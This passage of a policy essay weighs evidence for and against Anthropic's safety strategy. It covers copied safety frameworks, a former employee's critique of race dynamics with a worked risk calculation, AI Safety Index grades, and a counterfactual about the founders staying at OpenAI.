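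The best evidence for the strategy is that other companies copied Anthropic. Williams and Freund count eleven that adopted similar safety frameworks after 2023, and say the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Governments deserve some of the credit, because they persuaded sixteen companies to promise such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Still, they had Anthropic's policy to use as a model. Williams and Freund also worry that companies will copy the weaker version and use it as an excuse to loosen their own promises without adding the new reports.

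Nobody has measured how much Anthropic accelerated the race. Zarkesh thinks it did so in three ways: by advancing the frontier, by pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and by helping Chinese developers, who train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. All three are plausible, but OpenAI and Google were already competing hard and had plenty of money, so Anthropic's share of the acceleration could be large or small.

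The delayed training run suggests that Anthropic will accept some loss of speed. But the company says it can't promise to pause alone, so outsiders have little reason to count on it to give up its position.

### Zarkesh's objection

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that its staff are unusually altruistic, but he thinks this is part of the problem. People who believe their lab will handle powerful AI better than any other have a moral reason to keep it ahead, so any precaution that slows it down seems to endanger the world. Calvin had cited the company's blunt version of this reasoning, that "you can't do safety from second place".

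If Anthropic is the careful newcomer in the earlier invented example, it has a 30 percent chance of being first, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if it is first and 20 percent if a rival is. The overall risk is then 17 percent. A new precaution that cut Anthropic's own risk to 8 percent but also cut its chance of being first to 20 percent would raise the overall risk to 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 20 = 17.6 percent, so by this reasoning Anthropic should reject it.

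Now suppose the rivals' risk is really 12 percent. The precaution then lowers the overall risk from 11.4 to 11.2 percent, so Anthropic should adopt it. Whether to take the same precaution therefore depends on how risky Anthropic thinks its rivals are. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's staff have strong reasons to think poorly of rivals, because their own work is easier to justify if everyone else is worse. He found it deeply unsettling to think that work he was proud of might have done harm, and says he didn't see how biased his own reasoning was until he had left.

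Anthropic may still be right about its rivals. If they are much more dangerous, staying ahead may be the best policy even though it also suits the company. People who resign also have reasons to think badly of the place they left, though Zarkesh gives Anthropic more credit than most of its critics do. But he identifies a weakness in Anthropic's structure. The Trust and the founders' votes protect the company from greedy shareholders but not from well-meaning founders, who are his concern.

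He also thinks the old distrust makes a shared slowdown harder to arrange. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and give a rough idea of how fast they are improving. Labs usually guard these figures closely. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch, though he accepts that OpenAI may favour a slowdown based on this measure out of self-interest. Any such agreement would involve judgement calls, so each lab would have to trust the others to keep to its spirit. Anthropic's founders left partly because they couldn't trust Sam Altman to keep his word. That was a good reason to leave if they were right about him, but the same distrust would weaken any agreement that had to include OpenAI.

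### Safety ratings

In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including their risk assessments, governance and openness. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, slightly ahead of OpenAI, which also got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI at least as capable as people.

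In the previous edition, that July, Anthropic also had a C+, but OpenAI had a C and Google DeepMind a C−. If Anthropic were raising its rivals' standards, one would expect them to catch up like this. But the institute also changed some of its indicators, and five months is too short to show a trend. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, which favours companies that write good policies. The grades also predate the weaker scaling policy, the dispute with the Pentagon and the delayed training run.

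Outside reviews of particular reports can go deeper. Mowshowitz writes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. METR's agreement is reassuring about the models the report covered, though not about much more capable ones.

### If the founders had stayed at OpenAI

All of this compares Anthropic with its promises or its rivals. Whether leaving was the right decision depends on what would have happened if its founders had stayed, which nobody can observe.

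If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful. They and the colleagues who followed them out might have slowed the release of ChatGPT, or provided people who could run the company when the board dismissed Altman in 2023. There would also have been one fewer frontier lab.

Before Anthropic's founders left, Altman had rejected the veto over product releases that Amodei wanted. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever stayed to work on safety and resigned in 2024. Their experience suggests that staying would have gained the founders little, although the Amodeis' departure had removed some of the people who might have supported Leike and Sutskever. If the founders had stayed, they might also have left later and started the same company with less time to design its rules.

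Some evidence could still narrow the range of plausible answers:

- Internal records from OpenAI or Google could show whether they brought forward training runs or releases because of Anthropic. Lawsuits sometimes make such records public.
- If a rival adopted an expensive precaution soon after Anthropic did, without a government asking for it, that would support the race to the top. It would count against the strategy if rivals copied only the cheap precautions.
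- Anthropic could delay a profitable model while a rival was level with it. That would be much stronger evidence of its priorities than a delay while it was ahead.
- A risk report could conclude that the danger was high and that Anthropic should go ahead because others would anyway. The scaling policy requires the board and the Trust to approve such a report, so the trustees' decision would also show whether they are an effective check on the founders.
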